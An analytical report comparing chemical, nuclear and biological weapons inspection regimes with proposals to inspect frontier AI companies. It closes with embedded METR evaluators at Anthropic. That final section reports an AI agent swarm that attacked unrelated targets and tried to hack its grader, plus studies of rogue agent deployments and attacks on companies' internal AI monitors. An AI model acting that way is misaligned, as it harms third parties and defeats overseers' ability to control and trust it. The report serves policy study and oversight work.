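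The other provision lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if the inspection may threaten national security. This is hard to reconcile with the treaty. According to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, member states have no right to refuse a challenge inspection, which one country demands because it suspects another of cheating.

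American officials protect state secrets even during routine inspections of private plants. In its *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, the Bureau of Industry and Security promises to keep national security information and controlled military technology from inspectors. So the difference between trade secrets and state secrets is less clear in practice than the argument for inspecting AI companies implies. If a leading AI company did military work, a president with similar powers could bar inspectors even if the company's managers were willing to admit them.

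### Where the comparison weakens

The Convention allows challenge inspections at any site, declared or not, with 12 hours' notice. Britain and other countries have rehearsed them with the OPCW, but no country has ever requested one. The system therefore depends heavily on routine visits to sites that governments have declared, and a government making chemical weapons is unlikely to declare the factory. Syria joined in 2013, and inspectors spent the next decade trying to fill the gaps in its declaration. Wasil and colleagues count Syria's use of chemical weapons as a clear case of non-compliance. The OPCW investigated it through special missions instead of a challenge inspection.

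Andersson Sundén and colleagues think this happens because governments are reluctant to accuse a country backed by a great power. The problem would be at least as bad for AI, since the main suspects would be great powers themselves.

Most chemical plants also receive very few visits. At the 2024 rate, inspectors would need about 32 years to visit every plant in the largest group once. They carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, but only 80 in 2021, during the pandemic. The number has not fully recovered. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supported a return to 241.

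Inspectors could visit frontier AI companies more often than they visit chemical plants, because there are far fewer of these companies. Belfield's plan covers the five to ten biggest. The OPCW's industry inspections took 2,223 inspector-days in 2024. The same effort spread over ten AI companies would give each one about 222 inspector-days a year, enough to keep one inspector there on most working days. One person could not watch all of a company's offices and data centres, but inspectors could get to know a company much better than a chemist can get to know a plant in 24 hours.

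Even with more visits, inspectors of AI companies would still need to know what to look for. A chemical inspector can compare a sample with the OPCW's database, which holds mass spectrometry data on 4,711 chemicals. A match identifies the substance, whatever the company says about it. Nobody has a similar list of dangerous AI models, and a model's abilities can depend on how people prompt it or what tools they give it. Capability matters in chemical inspections too, since the largest group of plants is liable to inspection because of what its equipment could make. But even at those plants, inspectors look for signs of listed chemicals and do not have to decide how dangerous a new substance might be.

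The mass balance may transfer better to AI companies. A company's chips provide a fixed number of chip-hours each week, and inspectors could check whether the recorded computing jobs and idle time add up to that total. A large gap would suggest a hidden training run. But jobs can be mislabeled even when the hours add up, so inspectors would still have to look at what some of the jobs did.

### An AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW

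Andersson Sundén and colleagues developed their proposal after a research event in April 2026 that used arms control data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. They looked at 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties and found that agreements among many countries used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for agreements between two countries. They argue that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate, and they use the OPCW as the model, especially for its work with industry.

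The proposed AI inspections would rely less on site visits than the OPCW does. A monitoring network would track electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing use, and inspectors would visit a site when the data looked odd or a member state asked. The leading AI developers could also receive routine visits. Suspicious computing activity would trigger challenge inspections automatically, which would avoid the political problem of a government having to make an accusation. The proposal leaves open who would set the thresholds for these inspections, and a government that feared inspection could fight over them.

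Staffing would also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of OPCW and IAEA inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even the bottom of that range is almost four times the highest inspector's pay. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years in the job and already loses experienced people as a result. AI inspectors would have to keep up with methods that change every 6 to 24 months.

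Governments could pay inspectors more. A hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which is more than the OPCW's entire spending in 2024 but not much for the governments that would sign such a treaty. If governments paid ordinary civil service salaries, AI companies could hire the inspectors away. This would worry the other companies those inspectors had inspected, because a former inspector could keep every document confidential and still remember which training methods had worked.

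## Uranium enrichment plants under nuclear safeguards

A uranium enrichment plant resembles an AI company more closely than a chemical plant does, because its trade secrets are also dangerous knowledge. Urenco, a company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up in the early 1970s, enriches uranium for power stations. Its competitors would like to know how its machines work, and so would any government that wants a nuclear bomb. Friend reports in *URENCO Conference on GCEP Safeguards, held in December 2009* that plant operators, officials and inspectors agreed that the technology must remain a state secret. Inspectors have nevertheless had access to the most sensitive parts of such plants since the 1980s.

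### What a centrifuge plant does

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need fuel that is a few per cent uranium-235. To raise the share, operators turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into centrifuges, which spin at very high speed. The heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so operators connect many into a cascade, in which each stage passes richer gas to the next.

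The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, describe an operator who connects existing cascades in series. The first raises the uranium from 0.71% uranium-235 to about 5%, the second to 33.6% and the third to 94%, which is weapons-grade. Most of the effort goes into reaching 5%. Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 5 tonnes of separative work, the industry's measure of enrichment effort, from natural uranium, but only 1.2 tonnes from 5% reactor fuel. Goldston, Walker and Glaser estimate that a large commercial plant with ten days' output of reactor fuel in stock could make about 17 bombs' worth a month by rearranging an eighth of its capacity.

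Inspectors therefore need to see how the pipes connect the cascades, and those pipes are in the halls where the owner least wants visitors. But the most valuable secrets are inside the centrifuges, in the design of the rotors and bearings, which someone could use to build another plant.

### Getting into the cascade halls

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the IAEA, known as safeguards. The treaty did not settle how far inspectors could go inside an enrichment plant. In PNNL's *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an oral history from an American government laboratory, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors asked to enter Urenco's plant at Almelo, in the Netherlands, and were refused. They could stay outside, but from there they could not rule out enrichment above the declared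 level. Walker (2017) finds in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that disputes, particularly over access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard approach for more than a decade.

The Hexapartite Safeguards Project began in November 1980 to end this deadlock. Six countries took part (the United States, Japan, Australia and Urenco's three owners), along with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate. For an American plant, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981) narrowed 290 combinations of instruments, locations and purposes to ten worth studying. One option would have kept inspectors out of the halls. Plant staff would have carried sealed instruments inside while inspectors checked from a distance that the instruments were measuring in the right places. Gordon and colleagues thought this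 was the most technically difficult approach and might not be practicable.

Urenco's owners also quarrelled with each other. By late 1981, according to Walker, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch government would make its own deal with the IAEA for Almelo. The plant was commercial, but its technology mattered to three governments, and any of them could complicate an agreement.

In early 1983 the project settled on limited-frequency unannounced access, which allows a small number of surprise visits to the cascade halls each year. Under the terms described in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006), inspectors from the IAEA or Euratom could ask to enter during a routine inspection or turn up without warning, and the operator had to let them in within two hours. The project expected 4 to 12 such visits a year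 for plants with an annual capacity of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work. Two hours gives staff time to put away documents, but probably not to dismantle an illegal arrangement of pipes. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) notes that some countries do not allow these visits at night, at weekends or on company holidays.

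Inside the hall, inspectors may have to follow a fixed route. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) recommends routes that let them see the pipes they need to see while keeping proprietary equipment out of sight. It allows curtains and covers only where restricting access can't protect proprietary information. Each centrifuge's casing already hides its rotor, and designers can also conceal instrument displays that would reveal how the machines run.

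The inspectors compare the hall with an album of reference photographs, looking for new pipes, valves or places to withdraw gas. The photographs are sensitive too, so the album normally stays at the plant, in an enclosure that the IAEA and the national authorities seal jointly.

Inspectors can check the enrichment level by holding a radiation detector against a pipe carrying gas out of a cascade. The reading shows whether the uranium is low-enriched, meaning below 20% uranium-235, or highly enriched. Since 1996 they have also wiped surfaces with cloths to collect microscopic particles of uranium. Even a plant in normal operation releases tiny amounts of gas, so one that had secretly made highly enriched uranium would probably leave traces of it.

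Both methods have flaws. Friend reports that many delegates at Urenco's conference found the portable pipe detector cumbersome, and that the one in Britain became unreliable and went out of use in 2008. Particles collected on a cloth may have come from somewhere else. Analysing gas from the cascade would be more direct, but Durst and colleagues say plants seldom let inspectors take samples in the hall.

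Durst and colleagues stress that inspectors do not need to know how the centrifuge rotors work. Inspectors can find out what the centrifuges produce by taking measurements at a pipe. This method did more to make inspection possible than any legal difference between trade secrets and state secrets, since the rotor design is both.

### Accounting for the uranium

Inspectors do most of their routine work outside the halls. Uranium arrives and leaves in large steel cylinders, which they weigh, measure and sometimes sample. They check the results against the operator's records with a mass balance, as at a chemical plant. Because measurements are never exact, the results rarely match the records perfectly, and inspectors have to judge whether the difference is too large to be measurement error. According to Boyer and colleagues, the IAEA aims for a 50% chance of detecting, within a year, the diversion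 of low-enriched uranium containing 75 kilograms of uranium-235. For highly enriched uranium, it aims to detect, within a month and with "high confidence", the production of 25 kilograms.

The 1983 agreement left a gap in this system. If an operator secretly brought in extra uranium, enriched it to the normal level and removed it, the books would still balance. In 2006 Boyer and colleagues wrote that inspectors were visiting centrifuge plants as many as 17 to 21 times a year but could not detect this.

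They proposed a "mailbox", a tamper-resistant computer in which the operator would record what was in each cylinder and when staff connected it to the plant. Inspectors would then arrive at random and compare the records with the cylinders. The operator would have to commit to its story before knowing when anyone would check it. If undeclared cylinders are present on T days out of a possible T₀, the chance that at least one of r random inspections catches them is

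P = 1 − (1 − T/T₀)ʳ

In one example, an operator secretly uses a fifth of the plant's capacity and needs 19 days, out of 351, to make 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched form. Thirteen inspections a year would have about a 51% chance of detecting this. An operator might still take that risk once, but cheating repeatedly would be much riskier.

Instruments that run continuously could improve the odds of detection, but Goldston and colleagues point out that an operator could say part of the plant was offline for maintenance when staff were actually rearranging the pipes. Inspectors would have to visit every time or take the operator's word for it.

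### Secret plants and the Additional Protocol

Until the 1990s, inspectors concentrated on sites that countries had declared. They were good at accounting for uranium there, but Baker finds that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared nuclear facilities. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection, and after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, governments greatly strengthened the rules.

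The main result was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a model agreement that countries can add to their existing safeguards agreement. A country that accepts it must describe every building on its nuclear sites and declare related research, factories that make centrifuge parts, and trade in specialised equipment. Inspectors can then ask to enter any place on a nuclear site. According to Durst and colleagues, they must give two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection, and normally 24 hours otherwise.

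The protocol also lets the country and the operator use managed access to protect commercial secrets and information that could help someone build a bomb. They must say in advance what they want to restrict and why, and inspectors must still be able to get credible assurance that nothing undeclared is going on. If a plant hides too much, the matter can go to the IAEA's board. Britain's protocol, published by the UK government (2024), requires the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets".

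Baker knows of no major failure by the IAEA where the protocol is in force. That is a good record, though it would not include an undiscovered secret plant. Friend reports that some delegates thought there was a limit to how strict inspections of a declared plant should be, because beyond some point a government would build a secret one instead.

Inspectors also can't stop what they find. In December 2024, Iran agreed to more frequent and intensive inspections at its Fordow enrichment plant (Murphy, 2024, *Iran Accepts Tougher Oversight at Fordow Enrichment Plant, IAEA Reports*). A week earlier, the IAEA had reported that Iran was raising the plant's monthly production of 60%-enriched uranium from 5–7 kilograms to at least 35 kilograms.

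The countries that matter most for AI are largely exempt from nuclear inspections. The Hexapartite project concluded that its approach should apply equally to everyone with centrifuge technology, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, to accept inspections. Friend estimates that about three-quarters of the world's enrichment capacity was outside international inspection in 2009, mostly in those countries, and reports that some inspected operators found this unfair. An AI company would have the same complaint if its rivals abroad were exempt.

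### The Khan theft

The most damaging known leak of centrifuge technology came from an employee. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for an Amsterdam engineering firm, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. He had access to centrifuge designs and translated some of the documents from German. Khan took the designs to Pakistan, where he led the enrichment programme that helped the country build nuclear weapons. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

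The theft shows that excluding inspectors is not enough to protect secrets. A company that trusts hundreds of employees and contractors with its designs already risks leaks, and a few inspectors on a fixed route may add little to that risk. But the theft does not show that inspectors are harmless. Khan left the Netherlands five years before the Hexapartite project began, and the rules it produced keep inspectors away from the kind of documents he translated. Nobody knows how many inspectors would have leaked such documents if they had been allowed to read them. Friend records a related worry about IAEA employees, who, unlike those of Euratom and the enrichment companies, did not need security clearance from the country hosting the plant.

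Khan's case also counts against the premise that compensation can limit the harm from a leak, because Pakistan would still have had the centrifuges however much money a court awarded Urenco.

### What carries over to AI

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 of the tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries' nuclear programmes and looks for an equivalent of each in AI. Krawec considers how hard the equivalent would be technically, whether it would need international cooperation, who would support it and how soon it could start. Three of the tools serve as worked examples:

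| IAEA tool | Equivalent for AI | Feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Database of public information | A shared database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting by governments | Extra disclosures by AI companies, such as safety test results and incidents | Medium |
| Compulsory list of nuclear material | Confidential lists of the hardware in each data centre | Low |

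The database scores highest because researchers could build it without anyone's consent, but for the same reason it offers no evidence that AI companies would be easy to inspect. The hardware list is the closest of the tools to a real inspection. It scores lowest because no international body has the power to demand such a list, although Krawec considers the idea sound. The ratings therefore mostly reflect how soon people could put each tool in place.

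Some methods from enrichment plants would suit AI companies well. Durst and colleagues advise designers to lay out a plant so that inspectors arriving at two hours' notice will not see its secrets. An AI company could keep its training methods on separate systems from the records inspectors need, and store the inspectors' notes on its premises under a joint seal. It could also use a kind of mailbox, depositing a daily record of its computing jobs before knowing which day inspectors would check. The daily record would matter even more than at an enrichment plant, because two hours is enough time to stop a job or delete a file.

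Inspectors would have more trouble finding something to measure at an AI company than at an enrichment plant. Baker notes that uranium is relatively rare and gives off radiation, which makes it unusually easy to track. Inspectors can put a detector on a pipe and learn how enriched the gas is, but no instrument on the outside of a data centre can measure how dangerous a model is. The closest equivalent to uranium in AI is probably chips, which inspectors can at least count.

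A model's weights and the algorithms behind it are more like the centrifuge designs, which the IAEA has never tried to account for, than like the uranium. A stolen cylinder of uranium is missing from the plant, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and the only trace may be in logs that the company controls. An inspector could therefore find every file in place while a copy of the model was running in another country.

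## The failed inspection protocol for biological weapons

Company secrets helped to defeat an inspection system for biological weapons before it began. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can consult it directly or complain to the UN Security Council. By 1998, the council had never ordered an investigation (Tucker, 1998, *Strengthening the BWC*). The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while it belonged to the convention, and Wasil and colleagues note that it took defectors to expose the programme.

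Compliance is hard to check because the convention bans purposes rather than particular microbes or machines. Tucker gives the example of a vaccine against botulinum toxin, whose manufacturer has to make a large quantity of the toxin and deactivates it with formaldehyde only late in the process. Until then, a vaccine plant might look much the same to an inspector as a weapons plant.

### What the protocol would have added

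In January 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol, an additional treaty meant to promote compliance. More than 50 countries took part in the Geneva talks. In March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise text. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, lists the text's main elements as declarations, random visits, investigations and a new international organisation to carry them out.

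Under the protocol, each country would have declared its most relevant sites, such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants. Inspectors would have visited some of them at random, without any accusation, and could also have visited to clear up a gap or mistake in a declaration. A country that suspected a violation could have asked for an investigation of a site or an unusual outbreak of disease. During any visit, the host could have used managed access, under rules nearly identical to those for chemical plants.

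Countries disagreed most about the random visits, although there would have been few of them. In 1998 Sweden proposed 50 a year worldwide. Britain and most other European countries thought that random visits would keep declarations accurate and deter governments from misusing declared plants. The United States and Japan objected that the visits would burden industry and uncover nothing, since a government that cheated would probably do so at a secret site.

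### What the drug companies feared

Drug companies thought they had more to lose than chemical companies because so much of a drug's value lies in research. Tucker cites a valuation of more than $1 billion for the DNA sequences in the microbe that makes human insulin. A 1999 bill in the US Congress included a warning that a single strain of bacteria could represent a large part of a company's investment, according to *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000).

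A strain is also very easy to steal. A chemical sample contains a little of the product, but a sample from a fermenter may contain the living organism that makes the product, which a competitor could grow in any quantity. Even an inspector who took no samples might learn a lot by looking. The size of the equipment could reveal how large a market the company expected, its layout could reveal how the company kept costs down, and a new production line might reveal an unannounced drug.

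Companies also worried about their reputations, because an innocent drug company might find it hard to explain to customers why weapons inspectors had come. Seachrist reports in the trade publication BioWorld that industry representatives called the visits to clarify declarations a "low-hurdle challenge inspection".

In 1996 the American drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, endorsed the aims of the convention. But it wanted inspectors to come only after an accusation, and only if three-quarters of the new organisation's governing council voted to send them. It also wanted the inspected company to have the final say on what counted as a secret. By 2000 PhRMA and a group from the Federation of American Scientists had agreed on declarations, investigations and managed access. They still disagreed about visits without an accusation, which the scientists considered essential.

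Tucker blames some of this hostility on the White House, which largely left the drug companies out of its planning. By contrast, American negotiators had brought in the chemical industry's main trade association as early as 1978.

### Practice visits

Several countries, including Britain, Australia and Brazil, held practice visits at vaccine plants and other biological sites in the 1990s and generally reported that managed access could protect company secrets. Early experience with the chemical treaty was similar. GAO's *Arms Control* (2000) found that the first seven American companies inspected were generally able to protect their proprietary information. At a congressional hearing that September, a Pentagon official said that 270 inspections and other on-site activities at military facilities had, as far as the department knew, revealed nothing sensitive.

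Opponents were not persuaded. Christopher Shays, who chaired the hearing, found the chemical record somewhat comforting but doubted that the same safeguards would work where one microscopic organism "contains the blueprint" for a product (House Committee on Government Reform, *The Biological Weapon Convention*, 2001). American companies could also point to a bad experience in February 1994, when Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under an agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States. The State Department handled the visit poorly, and the industry became warier of foreign inspectors.

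The practice visits were also weak evidence that inspections would work. A friendly team at a plant with nothing to hide can test whether staff can protect a production process, but not whether inspectors would find a weapons programme. Covers that hide a valuable fermenter from a competitor would also hide an illegal one. So the more successfully companies protected their secrets, the easier it was for sceptics to call the visits useless. The industry's demand for strong managed access therefore probably hurt the protocol, even though managed access was meant to make inspections acceptable.

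### Why Washington rejected the text

On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley told the other delegations that the United States could not support the protocol, even with changes. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to concerns about proprietary information. Mahley also gave other reasons in his speech, reproduced in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), and company secrets were probably not the most important one.

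Mahley largely repeated the industry's argument about commercial secrets. He said companies would have to use the safeguards extensively, and inspectors might still work out proprietary information from what they saw. Heavy use of the safeguards could also look suspicious and invite false accusations from competitors or hostile governments.

The United States was also protecting state secrets. It had the most extensive biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and the Pentagon planned to spend more than $5 billion on chemical and biological defence between 2002 and 2007. Declarations and visits might have shown an enemy which diseases American troops could not yet treat or detect. The Pentagon and the CIA were doing secret biodefence research that inspectors might have exposed. These concerns about secrecy would have remained even if every drug company had welcomed inspectors.

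Mahley argued at greatest length that the visits would not catch anyone. He said that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of possibly relevant sites, and that they changed often. Countries would declare only some of these, inspectors would visit only some of the declared ones, and most visits would take place in countries unlikely to have a weapons programme. American officials had also concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information.

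The biology strongly supports this argument. According to Tucker, a few kilograms of dried anthrax are enough for an effective weapon, and a 50-litre fermenter could produce a deadly arsenal in weeks. Even so, United Nations inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s found strong circumstantial evidence of a weapons programme. They went through records and found that the government could not account for 17 tons of imported material for growing bacteria. But they had far more power than the protocol would have given inspectors, because the Security Council had imposed them on a defeated country.

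The US decision to reject the protocol infuriated its supporters. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision a huge mistake and said that several of the American concerns had no basis in the text. They pointed out that more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had just backed the chairman's text as the basis for a final decision. The Arms Control Association's *BWC Won't Harm Export Controls, GAO Says* (2003) reported that GAO later disputed another US objection, that the protocol would weaken controls on exports of dangerous biological materials.

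Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have failed even without the American rejection. Ward was deputy head of the American delegation until early 2001, so he had a reason to spread the blame, but he cites specific demands. Russia, which the United States suspected of still having a weapons programme, wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse investigations on national security grounds. In May 2001, China, Iran, Pakistan and others asked to go back to an older draft full of unresolved disagreements. Countries could back the chairman's text as a starting point and still insist on changes that others would never accept.

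Company secrets were only part of the reason the protocol failed. Concern about them weakened the proposed visits and lost the protocol a powerful ally in Washington, but biodefence secrets, doubts about whether visits could detect violations, and disputes between governments might have been enough to defeat it on their own. The case is still evidence against the premise that the law can limit the harm from a leaked trade secret, because drug companies opposed routine visits even though they had contracts, courts and the example of the chemical weapons treaty.

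### Attempts to bring verification back

The Obama administration did not revive the protocol, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation saw little change in American concerns about biodefence and drug company secrets. In December 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen it. The group's mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures", according to BWPP's *The BWC Working Group* (2023), but some of the old disagreements remain. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* reports that Iran is mainly interested in technology transfer and ending sanctions, while Russia has again proposed lists of dangerous microbes and equipment. Most Western countries reject Russia's idea of judging compliance by quantities, because the convention's ban depends on what the material is for.

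In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system. Two months later, NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) proposed what it called a politically feasible way to detect and deter biological weapons without stifling research. The convention still had no standing verification system in August 2026, according to Daley.

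### Two tests for dual-use technology

Vaynman and Volpe, whose 2023 article examines 24 technologies that countries have used to arm themselves, offer a more general explanation for such failures, based on two properties of a technology. The first is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If the two look alike, inspectors need to get closer. The second is integration, or how widely armies and the civilian economy use it. If it is widely used, inspectors who get close will see many secrets unrelated to the treaty. Inspection is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is widely used, because inspectors then need a lot of access and every visit is risky for the host.

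| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military and civilian versions look different | Long-range missiles since about 1970: the best prospects for a treaty | Warships and aircraft: treaties are possible with limited inspection or none |
| Military and civilian versions look alike | Nuclear technology: treaties need intrusive inspection, but countries can accept it | Biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons and drones: treaties usually fail or cannot be verified |

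A technology can become easier or harder to limit by agreement as it changes. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s space rockets and missiles looked different, and Washington could accept limits on missiles without inspections. Satellites became harder to limit as their uses multiplied, and talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly.

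This account fits biotechnology well but the chemical industry less well. Chemicals are also spread throughout the economy, and Vaynman and Volpe say that chemical and biological weapons both had a narrow role in armies. Yet they group chemical technology with nuclear technology, where inspection is difficult but possible. The two tests therefore do not fully explain why chemical plants got inspectors and drug plants did not. The number of sites, the tiny quantities needed for a biological weapon and how governments treated the two industries probably also mattered.

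Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to do badly on both tests. Military and civilian systems will probably look alike from the outside, and telling them apart may require access to their inner workings. AI will also have so many uses that governments and companies will fear what an inspector might learn. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that countries try to regulate how other countries use AI instead of what they build, although this means acting only after harm has occurred.

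Daley is more hopeful about the computing behind frontier AI, and places it between missiles and biology. A large training cluster is much easier to find than a 50-litre fermenter, though finding it does not show what it is for. Inspectors would also have only Belfield's five to ten companies to check, rather than the thousands of biological sites that worried Mahley.

This advantage may not last. Daley notes that more efficient training can produce the same abilities with less computation, and that a model can gain new abilities by doing more computation when it answers, without another training run. If dangerous models eventually need only a small number of ordinary chips, inspectors will face a problem much closer to the one in biology.

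A trained model resembles a valuable strain of bacteria. It holds much of the value of the company's research, and anyone who gets a copy can make more. But inspectors can test a model without taking a sample. They can give it tasks while the weights stay on the company's servers, and so learn a good deal about what it can do without being able to reproduce it.

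## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and other AI companies

Tests on a finished model reveal little about how the company trained it or what its staff have seen go wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of embedded evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has. They would check that Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down AI development, and pointed out that some banks already have government supervisors working alongside their staff.

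Part of the reason was an incident at a competitor in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, published a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour in August. Amodei cites it when he describes the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective". By this account, the agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, and urged every frontier AI company to act as if the incident had been its own.

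### The terms at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement on October 15. Six METR employees would get company laptops, desks and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in set categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures (the designs of the neural networks). METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

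These terms gave METR more freedom than it had before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement that let Anthropic block the whole review. They saw only the company's internal risk report. In the end, Anthropic redacted nothing.

The new arrangement puts the premise about leaks into practice. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about compute and training. It therefore shows the material to a few people who have agreed to limits on what they reveal, and the public gets their conclusions. The OPCW does much the same at chemical plants.

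METR then has to keep the secrets safe. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports two attacks. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, they tried to reach internal data through a part of METR's system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive in either case.

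The premise has held up so far, but under easy conditions. METR is an American nonprofit that doesn't build competing models, so its access is weak evidence of what would happen if the evaluators came from a rival company or government.

### What METR found

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, starting on August 12, about a month before Amodei's essay. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Their work came to almost 140 working days, about twelve times the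 average for an OPCW industry inspection in 2024.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

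These numbers depend heavily on how METR did the analysis. Other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says that lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when they start from an operator's accounts, but they can weigh the cylinders themselves.

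Readers of the assessment can check even less. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR also says that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, which sounds broader than the categories announced in October.

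Redaction protected the company's secrets, but it left anyone who doubts METR's judgement with little other evidence to rely on. Redaction matters less at a chemical plant, because other governments can see what kind of evidence the inspectors collect and have agreed on how to interpret it. There is no agreed way to measure the acceleration of AI research.

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and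 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but the wording could affect whether readers thought Anthropic was close to a danger point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Someone who read only the public report could not have checked this.

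### How deep the access goes

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, grades audits partly by how much the auditor can see, from public documents to a company's internal systems. At the highest level, checks would run continuously and work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR used internal models and private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to examine whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. In two other projects, evaluators spent three weeks attacking the systems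 that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents.

| What the evaluators worked with | Company and date of work or publication | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A written risk report | Anthropic, May 2026 | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| Internal models, their raw reasoning and private information about how the company used and monitored AI | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March 2026 | Agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust |
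| Internal monitoring systems | Anthropic, March 2026; OpenAI, October 2026 | New vulnerabilities at both companies |
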